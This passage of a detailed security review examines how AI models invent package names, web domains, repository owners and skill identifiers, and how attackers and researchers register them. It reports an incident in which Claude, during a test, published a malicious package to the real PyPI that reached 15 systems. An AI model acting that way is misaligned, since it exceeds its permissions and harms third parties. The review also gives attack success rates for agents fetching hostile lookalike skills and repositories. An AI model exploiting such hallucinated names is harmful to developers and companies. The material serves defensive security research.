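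A missing plugin is useful to an attacker only if the account that should host it is available to register. Li and Gao found that 15 to 35 percent of such accounts were available. Models also tended to place several invented plugins under a single account. One Llama model put 26 under one nonexistent account, so anyone who registered it would have controlled all 26.

### Why models invent names

Spracklen and colleagues call the underlying cause an open question. Researchers have proposed several explanations and tested some of them, usually by looking for patterns in the output. An explanation can fit the pattern of errors and still be wrong.

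One proposal is that models build names from familiar parts. A model that knows many packages for handling tokens and many with "guard" in their names may join the two words when someone asks for a package that protects tokens. Park read through examples of invented names and described many of them this way in *Slopsquatting*, a 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro. Li and Gao have more systematic evidence. They used a language model to compare the meaning of each invented name with the individual words of the request, and found a close match for 52 to 57 percent of names. In 5 to 11 percent of cases, the name was a word from the request. These figures suggest that the request supplies some of the material, but they don't show that the model combined two real names.

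Spracklen and colleagues tested whether invented names are misspellings of real ones by counting how many characters one would have to add, remove or change to turn each into the name of the nearest real Python package. Only 13.4 percent were within two changes, and 48.6 percent needed six or more. In Rust, Zheng and colleagues found 41 percent within two changes after setting aside the confused modules. Over half of Churilov's 104 shared names are a single change away from a registered package. Names close to real ones therefore seem more common among those that many models share, which are also the names an attacker would most want.

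Confusion between modules and packages is the best-supported explanation. It accounts for about 45 percent of the errors in Rust, and Zheng and colleagues found that models shared these errors much more often than other invented names. Churilov suggests that different models make the same mistake because several companies train on the same tutorials, which often refer to a package by its module name or a nickname, but Churilov did not look for the tutorials. In Python, the module name is correct in an import statement, but it becomes dangerous when the model or the user puts it after "pip install".

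Models may also invent names by stretching naming rules too far. Ember's code refers to some of its internal modules by names that look like separate npm packages, and models try to install them. PHP packages need both a publisher's name and a package name, and Li and Gao found that models often gave only one of the two. The models they tested also cited version 23 of a plugin that had reached only version 3. In Rust, a third of the invented names that weren't modules mistaken for packages lacked a hyphen found in the most similar real crate name. Churilov offers the same kind of explanation for the newer models' weakness in Python, where naming habits are less uniform than in JavaScript. This explanation is untested, and it would have to account for the 2024 models having the opposite weakness.

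Models may also borrow names from other programming languages. In the 2024 study, 8.7 percent of the invented Python names matched real JavaScript packages, while less than 1 percent matched packages in eight other registries combined. Zheng and colleagues traced 38.9 percent of the invented Rust names that recurred most often to other languages or platforms. Some of these matches must be coincidences, particularly those with npm, the JavaScript registry, which held about nine times as many packages as PyPI in 2024, but neither team estimated how many.

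Spracklen and colleagues compared requests based on questions and packages that were popular in 2023 with requests based on earlier ones. All 16 models invented more names for the recent group, by about 10 percent on average. The usual explanation is that a model can't know about a package that appeared after its training ended, so it might guess. That can't be the whole cause, because the five 2026 models in Churilov's study presumably learned from plenty of material from 2023, and every one of them still did worse on the same "recent" requests. Pooled over the five models, the rate rose from 2.28 to 3.10 percent for Stack Overflow questions and from 4.79 to 5.44 percent for the generated tasks. Perhaps less has been written about those topics, or they are harder for some other reason.

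Few of the invented names belonged to deleted packages. Spracklen and colleagues had expected many to match packages that existed when the models were trained but had since been deleted. They identified 12,871 packages that had left PyPI, and only 133 of them appeared among the 76,489 invented Python names.

Randomness explains only part of the problem. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next piece of text. Raising it produced more invented names in Python, with a sharp increase at extreme values, but had no consistent effect in Rust. When Djire and colleagues made their small models always choose the likeliest next piece, the average rate fell only from 29.7 to 25.6 percent. In many cases, then, the invented name comes from the model's likeliest choices, which fits with the names that came back in all ten reruns.

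### Coding agents

All the rates so far come from models that answered from memory. A coding agent can check a name before relying on it, so it should make fewer of these mistakes. The limited published evidence supports this.

Park first gave 100 programming tasks to 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Most answers contained no invented names, but occasionally one contained two to four. Park then took the ten tasks on which the models had invented the most names and ran them by hand in three coding tools. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can reason through a task and use tools, invented roughly half as many names as the models had on their own. Cursor invented even fewer when Park connected it to services for searching the web and reading current documentation, but it still sometimes listed a JavaScript tool from its search results as a Python package.

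Ten tasks are too few to give a reliable rate, and Park's selection favours the agents because it consists of tasks on which the models had done unusually badly. Those poor results were partly bad luck, so the models would probably have done better on a second attempt even without tools.

The tasks were also odd. They were written by a model that had been told to require several libraries less than a year old, and some asked for libraries that don't exist. One agent listed five packages, four of which were missing from PyPI, but the task had asked for all four by name. That agent failed to check the user's claims, which is a different weakness from inventing a name. Djire and colleagues found the same weakness in small models when they put made-up package names into their requests. The rate of nonexistent packages in the models' recommendations rose by up to 45 percentage points, and in Ruby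 it exceeded 80 percent.

Churilov left agents out of the 2026 study and did not vary how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. The study therefore can't show whether the newer models would have caught their own mistakes with more reasoning or a way to look things up.

### From a name to an installation

These experiments counted invented package names in text, and none measured whether anyone installed the packages. The likelihood that a name leads to an installation varies a good deal. An install command that a user can paste is more dangerous than a name in a list, but Spracklen and colleagues found such commands in only 7 percent of the output they studied. The rest of the names came from follow-up questions that a real user might never ask.

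The requests are not a sample of what people ask, either. About half were written from package descriptions, so most of them call for a package by design, and each request counts once, however often programmers would send it. A name that appears once in the laboratory, in answer to a common question, could therefore reach many more people than a name that appears often in answer to rare ones.

The counts also don't measure what happens at the registry. Churilov later found that somebody had registered about 1 percent of the invented names within six months, but a registration doesn't show whether a model sent anyone to the package. Publishing harmless packages under invented names and counting the downloads would give better evidence. Spracklen and colleagues considered publishing empty packages but decided against it because they thought it would mislead users and undermine the registry's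 integrity.

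## What registry and domain records show about who claims invented names

Registries and domain records help estimate *h*, the chance that a hostile party holds an invented name. They show when someone claimed a name and what they put there, but rarely why they claimed it.

### An accidental experiment

Churilov meant to keep the list of names that all five models had invented private for a while, and sent it to PyPI's security team and to Socket on April 29, 2026. The next day, the full list went into a public code repository by mistake, and then into an open archive, where people downloaded it 20 times. Churilov noticed the mistake on July 23 but did not clear the repository's history and restrict the archive until November 7. A stranger's copy of the repository is still public.

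The mistake made it possible to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. Churilov preregistered the test by writing down the groups, the outcome and the main comparison before checking any registry. The plan was stored on Churilov's own computer, so nobody else can confirm its date. The published group contained the 104 names that remained after the later recheck. The main comparison group contained 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, which should appeal to an attacker about as much as the published ones. Churilov then compared only names of similar length and frequency, which left 87 published names and 101 unpublished ones.

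By November 7, none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones had been registered. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a registration rate 6.9 percentage points lower for the published names to one 2.5 points higher.

The experiment therefore rules out a large effect but not a modest one. If 1 percent of unpublished names get registered, the test could reliably detect an effect only if publication raised that rate to about 10.5 percent. An increase from 1 to 3 percent would triple the risk and still fall within the interval. The list may also have had few readers. Thirteen of the 104 names had appeared in earlier versions of the paper, where they were easier to find. The only published name that anyone registered was one of those 13, though it was not among the 87 in the main comparison, and one case is too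 few to show that prominence matters.

The comparison could also hide an effect. Outsiders could register only 41 of the 109 Python names then on the published list, and nobody has checked how many of the unpublished names PyPI's rules also protected. Churilov had warned PyPI and Socket about only the published names, so any extra precautions would have covered only that group.

### What people registered

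People registered 25 of the study's 2,282 invented names (1.1 percent) within about six months. Among the unpublished names, the median registration came 89 days after the start of the period, and the earliest came after 13 days.

Churilov mostly relied on the registries' descriptions of these packages rather than opening them. One of the 25 had contained malware. npm had already replaced it with a placeholder, and the malware record dates from after the models produced the name. Another was an empty package that its publisher described as a name reservation. The package registered under a name from the published list was also empty, which Churilov confirmed by listing the files in its archive without running anything. Nobody has reported what the other 22 contain, so between 1 and 23 of the packages could be hostile.

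People registered 1 of the 104 names that all five models invented, about the same rate as for the other names (24 of 2,178). An attacker collecting names from models would want the shared ones most, so this is mild evidence that few people were collecting them. But the shared names are often very close to real ones, and registries tend to block such names, which limits what can be concluded from the low rate. Aikido, a security company, notes that npm now refuses new names that are too similar to existing packages.

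The study has no control group of equally plausible names that models don't invent. PyPI had about 857,000 registered names in July 2026 and npm about 4.2 million, and programmers keep choosing new ones for ordinary reasons. Some of the 25 registrations would probably have happened without language models, but the data can't show how many.

### Names that once carried malware

Churilov also found that at least 23 of the package names the models suggested had previously hosted malware. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the malicious packages with placeholders before the models produced the names. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages are gone but their records remain in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages. Fifteen more npm names belonged to packages that someone had unpublished, and two of these also had malware records.

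Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting, because models keep suggesting them after the registries have removed the malware. The 13 npm names are the least exposed, since npm now holds them and a developer who installed one today would get a harmless placeholder.

The records show that models and attackers sometimes arrive at the same name, but not why. Attackers may have taken the names from a model's output, or they may have chosen likely typing errors that a model then produced independently. The models may also have learned the names from web pages that mentioned the malicious packages.

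### Invented web domains

Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting* (2026) describes a much larger search for invented web domains. An automated system researched 913 brands and wrote 685,339 questions about their websites and services. It asked two models these questions at three temperature settings and collected 2.1 million different web addresses. About 37 percent of the addresses led nowhere. Security systems flagged another 13,229, or 0.6 percent, as malicious, and two-thirds of those distributed malware.

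These percentages don't measure what ordinary users would see. Unit 42 designed the questions to exploit known weaknesses, such as models' tendency to accept a false premise. The two unnamed models were small, inexpensive ones from 2025, and newer or larger models may behave differently. The publisher, Palo Alto Networks, also has a commercial interest in the threat. *How AI Hallucinations Create New Security Risks for Users* promotes the company's "Advanced Phantom Squatting Detectors", and the study ends with a list of products.

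The 13,229 malicious addresses endanger anyone who follows them, but they don't show that attackers anticipated the models. Some could be old malicious sites that the models saw in training. Unit 42 argues that the models can't have learned the malicious domains it identified, because both models came out before anyone registered those domains. But an attacker registered one domain in the study, which imitated a bank in the United Arab Emirates, on April 1, 2025, about two months before the second model's release. That model may still not have seen the domain, since training data usually ends well before release, but the release date doesn't prove this.

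### How many domains an attacker could register

Unit 42 reports about 250,000 invented domains that nobody has registered, which is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown of the 809,455 dead addresses. The model invented a page on a real website in 49.7 percent of them, and a subdomain (a prefix such as "billing" in front of a real domain) in 39.5 percent. An outsider can't claim either, because the domain's owner controls both. Only the remaining 10.8 percent, about 87,630 addresses, had an unregistered root domain, the part that anyone can buy.

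Each address has one root domain, so 87,630 addresses can contain at most 87,630 different unregistered root domains, about a third of 250,000. Unit 42 says it took the parent domain of every dead address and kept those that were unregistered. But by its definitions, the invented pages and subdomains all belong to domains that already exist, so they can't account for the missing 160,000 or more.

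Unit 42 may have classified addresses by their form, counting an invented subdomain of an invented domain as a subdomain error. Several addresses in its case studies have this form, including one from the Montana Empire case described below. If Unit 42 did this, the 250,000 could be right and the 10.8 percent too low. Alternatively, the 250,000 could include subdomains that no outsider can register, in which case the true number is below 87,630. The published figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

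One model produced dead addresses 44.6 percent of the time, and the other 27.5 percent. If the classification is right, the second model still produced more than half of the addresses whose root domain was unregistered, because it more often invented the whole domain.

### The registrations that Unit 42 foresaw

Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watchlist and monitored new registrations, which is how it arrived at its lead times of 18 to 51 days. It describes six cases, including one where the attacker came first:

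| What the site imitated | Time from the model's answer to registration | What Unit 42 reports |
|---|---|---|
| A national postal service's online marketplace | 23 days | The Montana Empire phishing kit |
| A national postal service | 51 days | A malicious Android app |
| A sports-betting company | 45 days | A fake login page aimed at Bangladesh |
| A competing betting company | 40 days | A similar page by the same attacker |
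| A regional European bank | 35 days | A domain that someone had registered before |
| A large bank in the United Arab Emirates | Registered 11 months earlier | A page for stealing company logins |

The shortest lead time in these cases is 23 days, so the 18-day case must be one that Unit 42 doesn't describe. Unit 42 also includes a seventh domain in its list of technical indicators, apparently imitating an employee-benefits site, but gives no date or explanation for it.

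Unit 42's best-documented case is Montana Empire. On March 8, 2026, Unit 42's system collected 13 addresses on one invented domain that resembled a postal service's marketplace. Both models produced the domain at every temperature setting. An attacker registered it on March 31, and Unit 42 noticed the registration the same day. The attacker put up a copy of the marketplace that collected payment details and identity documents. The site's operator could also approve stolen one-time passwords by hand through a control panel.

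The attacker had built the site with an AI coding assistant and left the assistant's project folder in a downloadable archive. Citing session logs, Unit 42 reports that the attacker used the assistant to copy the real shop, write the server software and set up a way to send stolen data to the messaging service Telegram. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker and Unit 42's own system arrived at the domain "via the same mechanism", a language model's prediction.

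The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. It shows that a model helped write the site, but none of the logged activities that Unit 42 describes involved choosing the domain. An attacker imitating a well-known marketplace could have thought of a similar name without help. Unit 42 also doesn't report that any model sent a visitor to this site or any of the others.

### From a registration to a motive

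People invented plausible brand domains long before language models did. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2017) studied "combosquatting", the registration of domains that combine a brand with another word. They searched almost six years of internet records for 268 popular trademarks and found 2.7 million such domains, or roughly 10,000 per trademark. About 40 percent added a single word or similar element to the brand, and the added words tended to relate to the brand's business. One of their examples added "login" to a famous brand, as did one of the betting domains that Unit 42 predicted.

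*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that 33.9 percent of the phishing domains it examined had a brand name in the domain or subdomain. A watchlist of tens or hundreds of thousands of plausible brand domains can therefore be expected to match some phishing registrations even if no attacker consults a model.

A better test would compare the invented domains with equally plausible ones that the models did not produce. If people registered the invented domains sooner or more often, that would suggest a connection to the models' output. Unit 42 reports no such comparison. It also doesn't say how many watchlisted domains people registered during the monitoring, or how many of those registrations were harmless, so readers can't calculate its success rate. Someone registered the two betting domains within 18 minutes of each other, through the same registrar and with the same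 privacy service, which looks like a phishing operation targeting several brands at once. Such an operation probably wouldn't need a model to suggest names, though it might use one.

Package registries pose the same problem. Raj and Sahu found that half of the 179 package recommendations their detector flagged as invented were for packages that already existed on PyPI. They describe these packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes of popular projects. The detector relied mainly on how many maintainers a package had and whether it linked to a GitHub page, which are better evidence of neglect than of malice. One old package, "pil", accounted for 36 of the flags.

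The developer Tim Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*, looked up four of Raj and Sahu's examples. The package "tabula" formats text tables and last had a release in November 2012, but models usually recommend it as a tool for extracting tables from PDF files. "Haystack" searches a computer's memory for data structures and last had a release in 2017. The version of "faiss" on PyPI dates from 2019, and "pil" has been dormant for years. These dates show that at least "tabula", "haystack" and "faiss" predate AI coding assistants, so their publishers can't have been exploiting the assistants' mistakes. A user who installs one of them still gets the wrong software, and an attacker who took over its publisher's account could exploit the model's mistaken recommendations.

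Defenders also claim invented names. Brand owners buy domains to keep them from phishers, which is why Unit 42 removes harmless registrations from its watchlist. Researchers and registries reserve package names. The number of claimed names can therefore rise because protection is improving.

Whether attackers get domain names from models matters less for estimating the present danger than for predicting how it will grow. When a model recommends a phishing domain, the user is in the same danger whether the phisher took the name from the model or chose it independently. But if attackers do collect names from models, the danger could grow quickly as more of them learn to do it.

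### What the rates would mean for one organisation

Suppose that a company's developers receive 10,000 package mentions from models like the ones Churilov tested. At an error rate of 4.5 percent, 450 of the mentions would be wrong. If outsiders register 1.1 percent of the wrong names over the following six months, the expected number of mentions that point to a newly registered package is

10,000 × 0.045 × 0.011 ≈ 5

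These five mentions are not necessarily attacks. If the packages resemble the 25 in Churilov's study, one of which has a malware record, about 0.2 mentions per 10,000 would be hostile, or one in 50,000. If all 22 unexamined packages were also hostile, the figure would be about 4.6, or one in 2,200. The uncertainty about what the packages contain is much larger than the sampling error in the 1.1 percent, which alone would allow roughly three to seven mentions instead of five.

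The calculation assumes that all 10,000 mentions come after the six months. If the company received them at a steady pace during that time, some would come before anyone had registered the name, and those installations would fail. With a typical delay of 89 days before registration, that would cut the five to between two and three. The calculation also leaves out names that somebody had registered before the period began, including old packages such as "tabula".

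The 1.1 percent is a share of distinct names, so applying it to mentions also assumes that registered names come up as often in the models' answers as unregistered ones. In Churilov's data, each of the 104 shared names would appear about 1.8 times per 10,000 mentions on average, while each of the others would appear about 0.1 times. An attacker who claimed ten average shared names would add about 18 dangerous mentions per 10,000 to the original five, although the share of invented names held by outsiders would rise only from 1.1 to about 1.5 percent. A company monitoring registrations would therefore learn more from watching a short list of frequently invented names than from tracking the overall rate.

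The 4.5 percent may also be too high for a company that uses coding agents. Schipper searched a month of coding-agent records on one computer and found 121 install commands naming 34 different packages. The only name missing from the registries belonged to a tool that Schipper had written and never published. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because even at an error rate of 4.5 percent, about one in five samples of 34 names would contain no invented ones.

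## Trials in which researchers claimed the names themselves

Registry and domain records show who holds an invented name, but not whether anyone tries to install what is there. A researcher can find out by claiming the name first, publishing something harmless under it and counting the installations. This sets *h* to 1 in the exposure formula, so the count gives an estimate of *N* × *p* × *a* for that name. It is hard to determine who or what made each installation.

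### An empty package with thousands of downloads

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a command-line tool called huggingface-cli, which Python programmers get by installing the package huggingface_hub. In late 2023, PyPI had no package called huggingface-cli, but models kept recommending one. Lanyado, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports finding the name while asking four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, 47,803 programming questions. Between 22.2 and 64.5 percent of the answers contained an invented package, depending on the model. An attacker couldn't have claimed all of these names, because many of those for Go, a language with no central registry, pointed to accounts or domains that somebody already owned, and many of those for .NET began with a prefix reserved for a company such as Microsoft.

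In December 2023, Lanyado published an empty package named huggingface-cli. To estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners, Lanyado also published a package with a nonsense name. In three months, huggingface-cli had more than 30,000 downloads that Lanyado calls "authentic", but Lanyado's post doesn't give the count for the nonsense package or explain how Lanyado subtracted the scanner downloads. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024, and neither account explains the difference.

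Even 15,000 downloads suggest that many people or programs were using the name, but not that they got it from a model. SecurityWeek's *AI Hallucinated Packages Fool Unsuspecting Developers* attributes the downloads to AI recommendations, whereas *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* says that generated code, bad advice on message boards and users' own errors are all possible causes. A programmer who knows the tool as huggingface-cli could easily type that name after "pip install" without a model's help. The number of downloads can also exceed the number of people, because a server that builds and tests software may reinstall a project's packages every time the code changes.

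*AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (The Register, 2024) reports that by February 2024 the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba project, included the command to install Lanyado's package. Anyone who followed them would have installed it without consulting a model. The article describes Alibaba as fooled by AI, which is plausible, but nobody has shown where the command came from. Lanyado's package may have helped the mistake survive, because the command would have failed when tested before December but ran without an error afterwards. Alibaba has since removed it from the instructions.

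### One mistake in 237 repositories

Two years later, a similar trial began with instructions written for agents. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido describes searching GitHub for commands that use npx, a tool that runs an npm package, downloading it first if necessary. More than 200 repositories contained instructions to run react-codeshift, a package nobody had published. The name looks like a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen claimed the name on January 14, 2026, and left the package empty.

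By then the number of repositories had reached 237, and Eriksen traced them all to one commit (a recorded change to a project's files) from October 17, 2025. The commit added 47 agent skills written by a model, apparently without human review, and at least two of the skills contained the command. About 100 of the repositories were copies of the original project that kept the file in the same place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese.

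The figure of 237 is therefore weak evidence of how often models invent this name. A model may have made the mistake once, in a single batch of files, and people then spread it. An agent that loads one of these skills gets the wrong name from its instructions rather than inventing it. This makes react-codeshift a borderline case, much like a company's faulty documentation, except that a model wrote the document.

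The package had about 74 downloads on the first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. Eriksen attributes the first day's downloads to security scanners and mirrors (servers that keep copies of a registry). Eriksen thinks the other 12 came from agents following the skills, because downloads of an unused package normally drop to zero after the first day. This is a reasonable guess, since the files were written for agents, but the only evidence is daily totals. A few people copying the command by hand, or a few slow scanners, would have produced the same numbers.

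### How to read a download count

In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen reports on a larger set of 128 npm names that appeared in documentation or code although nobody had published them. Aikido claimed 14 of these in July 2025 and the rest in January 2026. Eriksen estimates that each new release of a package attracts 60 to 100 downloads from scanners and mirrors. Four of the packages had between 83 and 99 downloads in total, about as many as a single release would attract from those sources.

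Other packages in the set had steady downloads that can be explained without AI. The most downloaded, openapi-generator-cli, had 48,356. People commonly use that name for a real tool whose package has a longer name, and a GitHub search finds about 650 mentions of the command. Developers and build servers run such commands with or without an agent. Downloads across the set dipped around the December holidays, which suggests that people's working habits affected them, but agents working for those people would also have been less active then.

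Downloads were concentrated in a few of the 128 packages, so the total of 121,539 overstates how widespread the problem was. Eriksen gives individual counts for 14 packages, which add up to 108,161. The other 114 averaged about 117 each, not far above the burst of downloads from a single release. Scanners may also explain the busiest day, January 16, 2026, when the packages had 4,236 downloads, more than in an average week. Aikido claimed 114 names that month, and publishing 40 to 70 of them that day would have been enough to cause the whole peak.

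Lanyado's nonsense package was a better check than a rule of thumb because it measured automated traffic directly, but it counted only scanners that download every package. A scanner that looks up packages mentioned in public code would have downloaded huggingface-cli but not the nonsense package. Like the registry and domain studies, these trials lacked a control group of equally plausible names that models don't produce.

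A package can also contact its publisher when it runs. Such a message can't come from a mirror, which only stores files, but it can come from a scanner. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes an incident during a test by Anthropic in which Claude found a document telling developers to install a package that PyPI didn't have. Claude published a malicious package under that name on the real registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and reached 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner that routinely installs new packages to analyse them. A message from a running package is therefore good evidence that an agent installed it only if the message also identifies the program that started the installation.

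### Messages from inside company networks

Alon Hertz and other researchers at an Israeli startup collected that information in a trial reported in September 2026. They began with llms.txt files, a format that Jeremy Howard of Answer.AI proposed in September 2024. A website places the file at its top level for AI models to read (rud.is, 2026). The file gives the project's name, a short summary, and links with brief descriptions. A companion file, llms-full.txt, contains the full text of the linked pages. The format isn't an official internet standard, but it has spread widely. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* covers more than 326,000 of these files on .com domains alone.

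According to Schneier, the researchers scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue). They found 8,265 files, more than the number of domains because many sites had both kinds. On 120 sites (1.9 percent), a file pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. They registered a handful of these names and published packages that contacted their server when run. The first message came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour. A few dozen more followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups.

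Each message listed the parent processes, the chain of programs that had started the installation. Such a list can show whether a coding agent, a scanner or a person typing a command was responsible. The lists included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes. This is much stronger evidence than the 12 downloads of react-codeshift, because it shows that agents were involved in installations inside companies' networks.

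The lists can't show where an agent found the name or whether a person approved the command. The agent may have read the llms.txt file, an ordinary documentation page with the same mistake, or neither. The trial also gives no installation rate, since nobody knows how many agents read the same files and installed nothing. The 120 sites aren't a count of names that models invented. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* gives invented documentation as only one of several possible causes and doesn't report how common each was.

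A company could easily miss the problem even if it guarded its llms.txt file against changes, because the files in Hertz's trial didn't change. To catch it, a company would have to keep checking that every package and domain in its documentation still belongs to the right owner. *The file nobody watches* (webhosting.today, 2026) found that none of 110 hosting companies that publish an llms.txt file had a control that would detect even a change to it.

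### Harmless copies of repositories and skills

Spira and colleagues ran the agents themselves, so they didn't have to identify visitors. Their HalluSquatting trial shows what an agent does when it gets a name wrong, and what happens if the content under that name is malicious. It doesn't measure how many other people's agents would request such a name.

A repository's address on GitHub includes its owner's name, which users often leave out when they ask an agent to fetch a project. The model then has to supply it. The team asked six models for the addresses of ten popular repositories created in 2025 and five created between 2013 and 2018. The models were wrong 92.4 percent of the time for the new repositories and 0.9 percent for the old ones, probably because most of the new ones appeared after the models' training. (The paper's abstract puts the rate for repositories at "up to 85%" without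 saying which test that refers to.)

In 27 percent of the answers about new repositories, the wrong address contained an owner's name that anyone could register. Some of these names were so predictable that an attacker could have guessed them without querying a model.

The rates also depended heavily on the software around the model. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, got 82 percent of its addresses for the new repositories wrong. In Cursor's command-line tool, four of the six models were wrong only 1.5 to 8 percent of the time, mainly because they usually searched the web before fetching anything. Such figures can go out of date within months. With one model and one repository, the January 2026 version of Cursor's tool was wrong in 65 to 75 percent of runs. In the April version, the rate ranged from 5.6 to 90 percent depending on how the user worded the request.

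For skills, Spira and colleagues used ClawHub, a marketplace with more than 56,000 skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Every skill has a title for people to read and a separate identifier for installing it, and the two can be very different. The team asked OpenClaw to install 14 skills by title, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts (91 percent), the assistant chose an identifier that nobody had registered, and for ten of the skills it did so every time. The team had picked these 14 because their titles seemed likely to cause mistakes, so the 91 percent is not an estimate of the error rate for other skills on ClawHub.

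The team registered the wrong identifiers, along with the wrong owner's name for one repository, and filled them with working copies of the real skills and project, so anyone who arrived by mistake would have received the software they wanted. The team tested attacks with versions that contained hostile instructions and a program that stole planted credentials or gave the attacker control of the command line. The table shows how often each agent fetched the copy, and the overall rate at which it both fetched the copy and ran the program.

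| Agent and model | What it fetched | Fetched the copy | Overall success of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | Repository | 10 of 20 | 20% |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Repository | 7 of 20 | 25% |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | Repository | 17 of 20 | 30% |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | Repository | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro | Repository | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | Repository | 20 of 20 | 65% |
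| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | Skill | 10 of 10 | 40% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | Skill | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Skill | 10 of 10 | 100% |

ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, two smaller assistants that use ClawHub, also reached 100 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only GPT-5.4 Codex fully inspected the skill's program before running it, and it refused in six of ten trials. With so few trials per agent, the differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

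ClawHub replied that registering a name isn't enough for an attack, because ClawHub scans new skills and blocks malicious ones. The trial couldn't test this because the published skills were harmless, but Spira and colleagues cite a count of 824 malicious skills found on the marketplace. NanoClaw's developers replied that their assistant runs in an isolated container, so an attacker who took it over couldn't reach the rest of the computer. That limits the damage, but the attacker could still take any data the user had given the assistant.

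### Running code on strangers' machines

Researchers who interfered less with strangers also learned less about them. Lanyado and Eriksen published empty packages and learned only how many times they were downloaded. Spracklen and colleagues had decided against publishing even empty packages because they thought it would be too misleading. Hertz's group learned which programs had installed its packages, but only by running code on the computers of companies that hadn't agreed to take part.

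The group could argue that the companies were already exposed, since anyone could have claimed the names, and that no criminal could claim them while the researchers held them. A list of running programs is also much less sensitive than a password. But a security team that finds an unknown package contacting an outside server can't tell that it belongs to a researcher, and may have to treat it as a break-in. Schneier and TechRadar mention neither an ethics review nor any advance warning to the companies.

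Spira and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board. Their ethics appendix says they added the hostile material only to copies on their own machines, but the main text says they "briefly populated" the public repository with it. If the main text is right, a stranger's agent could have fetched the hostile version during that time. The appendix also says the team made the repository private between experiments, which would have reduced the risk.

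Registries could search their logs of failed requests for a list of invented names to estimate the demand for each one before anybody claimed it. The logs might not show whether a request came from an agent or a person, but no stranger would have to run a researcher's code.

Researchers who claim a name have to decide what happens to it afterwards. Aikido has kept react-codeshift as a harmless placeholder. Spira and colleagues removed their skills and deleted their repository when the study ended, which could let someone else claim the names unless the platforms reserve them. ClawHub told the team in May 2026 that it was considering reserving the riskiest names.

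## Malicious campaigns attributed to invented or agent-targeted names

Security companies have described several batches of malicious packages as slopsquatting. The label implies that the packages were malware, that their names came from models' mistakes, and that a model led somebody to install them. An analyst can check for malware by examining the code. Showing where a name came from is harder. At a minimum, somebody has to ask models ordinary questions and see whether they produce the name. Even if they do, the attacker may have thought of it independently, as in the Montana Empire case. Linking an installation to a model requires a record from the victim, such as an agent's log or a project's change history.

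### PhantomRaven

In October 2025, the security company Koi Security reported 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads in total. It named the campaign PhantomRaven. The first packages had appeared in August, and 80 were still available when Koi Security found them. Once installed, a package sent its publisher the user's email address, a description of their computer and details of the systems that build and test their software. Koi Security said the packages also stole access tokens for npm and GitHub.

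Koi Security argued that models had invented the names, since they were plausible short forms of real ones. For example, unused-imports drops the prefix from eslint-plugin-unused-imports, a real add-on for a tool that checks JavaScript code. Two other examples drop a similar prefix. Koi Security considered such names close enough to the real ones for a model to suggest them, but too different to be ordinary typosquats. It may be right about what a model might suggest, but it reports no test in which a model recommended any of the 126 names.

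It also says that people installed the packages on a model's advice. As evidence, it cites other packages that listed PhantomRaven packages as dependencies. This shows that the wrong names got into other people's projects, but a person could have put them there as easily as a model. The download total doesn't support the claim either, because by Eriksen's estimate, scanners and mirrors would account for roughly 8,000 to 13,000 of the downloads if each package had a single release, and for more if it had several.

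The full list of names fits dependency confusion better than slopsquatting. Eighteen of the 126 names begin with a scope, a prefix that normally identifies the organisation behind a package, and some scopes refer to real organisations such as GitLab. Other names look like those of internal projects, including a pensions website and an electronic-voting system.

Two days after Koi Security's report, *PhantomRaven* (2025), from the security company Sonatype, added 83 packages to the count, bringing the total to more than 200. It described the campaign as "brandjacking", or trading on the names of companies such as Adobe and Airbnb, and did not mention names invented by models. One name on its list looks like a placeholder from sample instructions, which readers are supposed to replace with their own. Someone could have compiled a similar list by searching public code and documentation for names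 that weren't on npm, much as Eriksen did.

One package on Sonatype's list jumped from version 1.0.3 to version 99.0.0. A very high version number is useful in dependency confusion, where the attacker's package must outrank another of the same name, but not in slopsquatting, where there is no other package to outrank.

Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, traced another 88 packages for the security company Endor Labs. The publisher had released them in three waves between November 2025 and February 2026, using more than 50 disposable accounts. Misal and Raj also call the names slopsquatting, but they give other explanations in their breakdown. Some names copied a company's private packages. Many others left the scope off a real package's name, and they say the publisher was betting that developers would forget to type it. A model might make the same mistake, but Misal and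 Raj don't report testing one.

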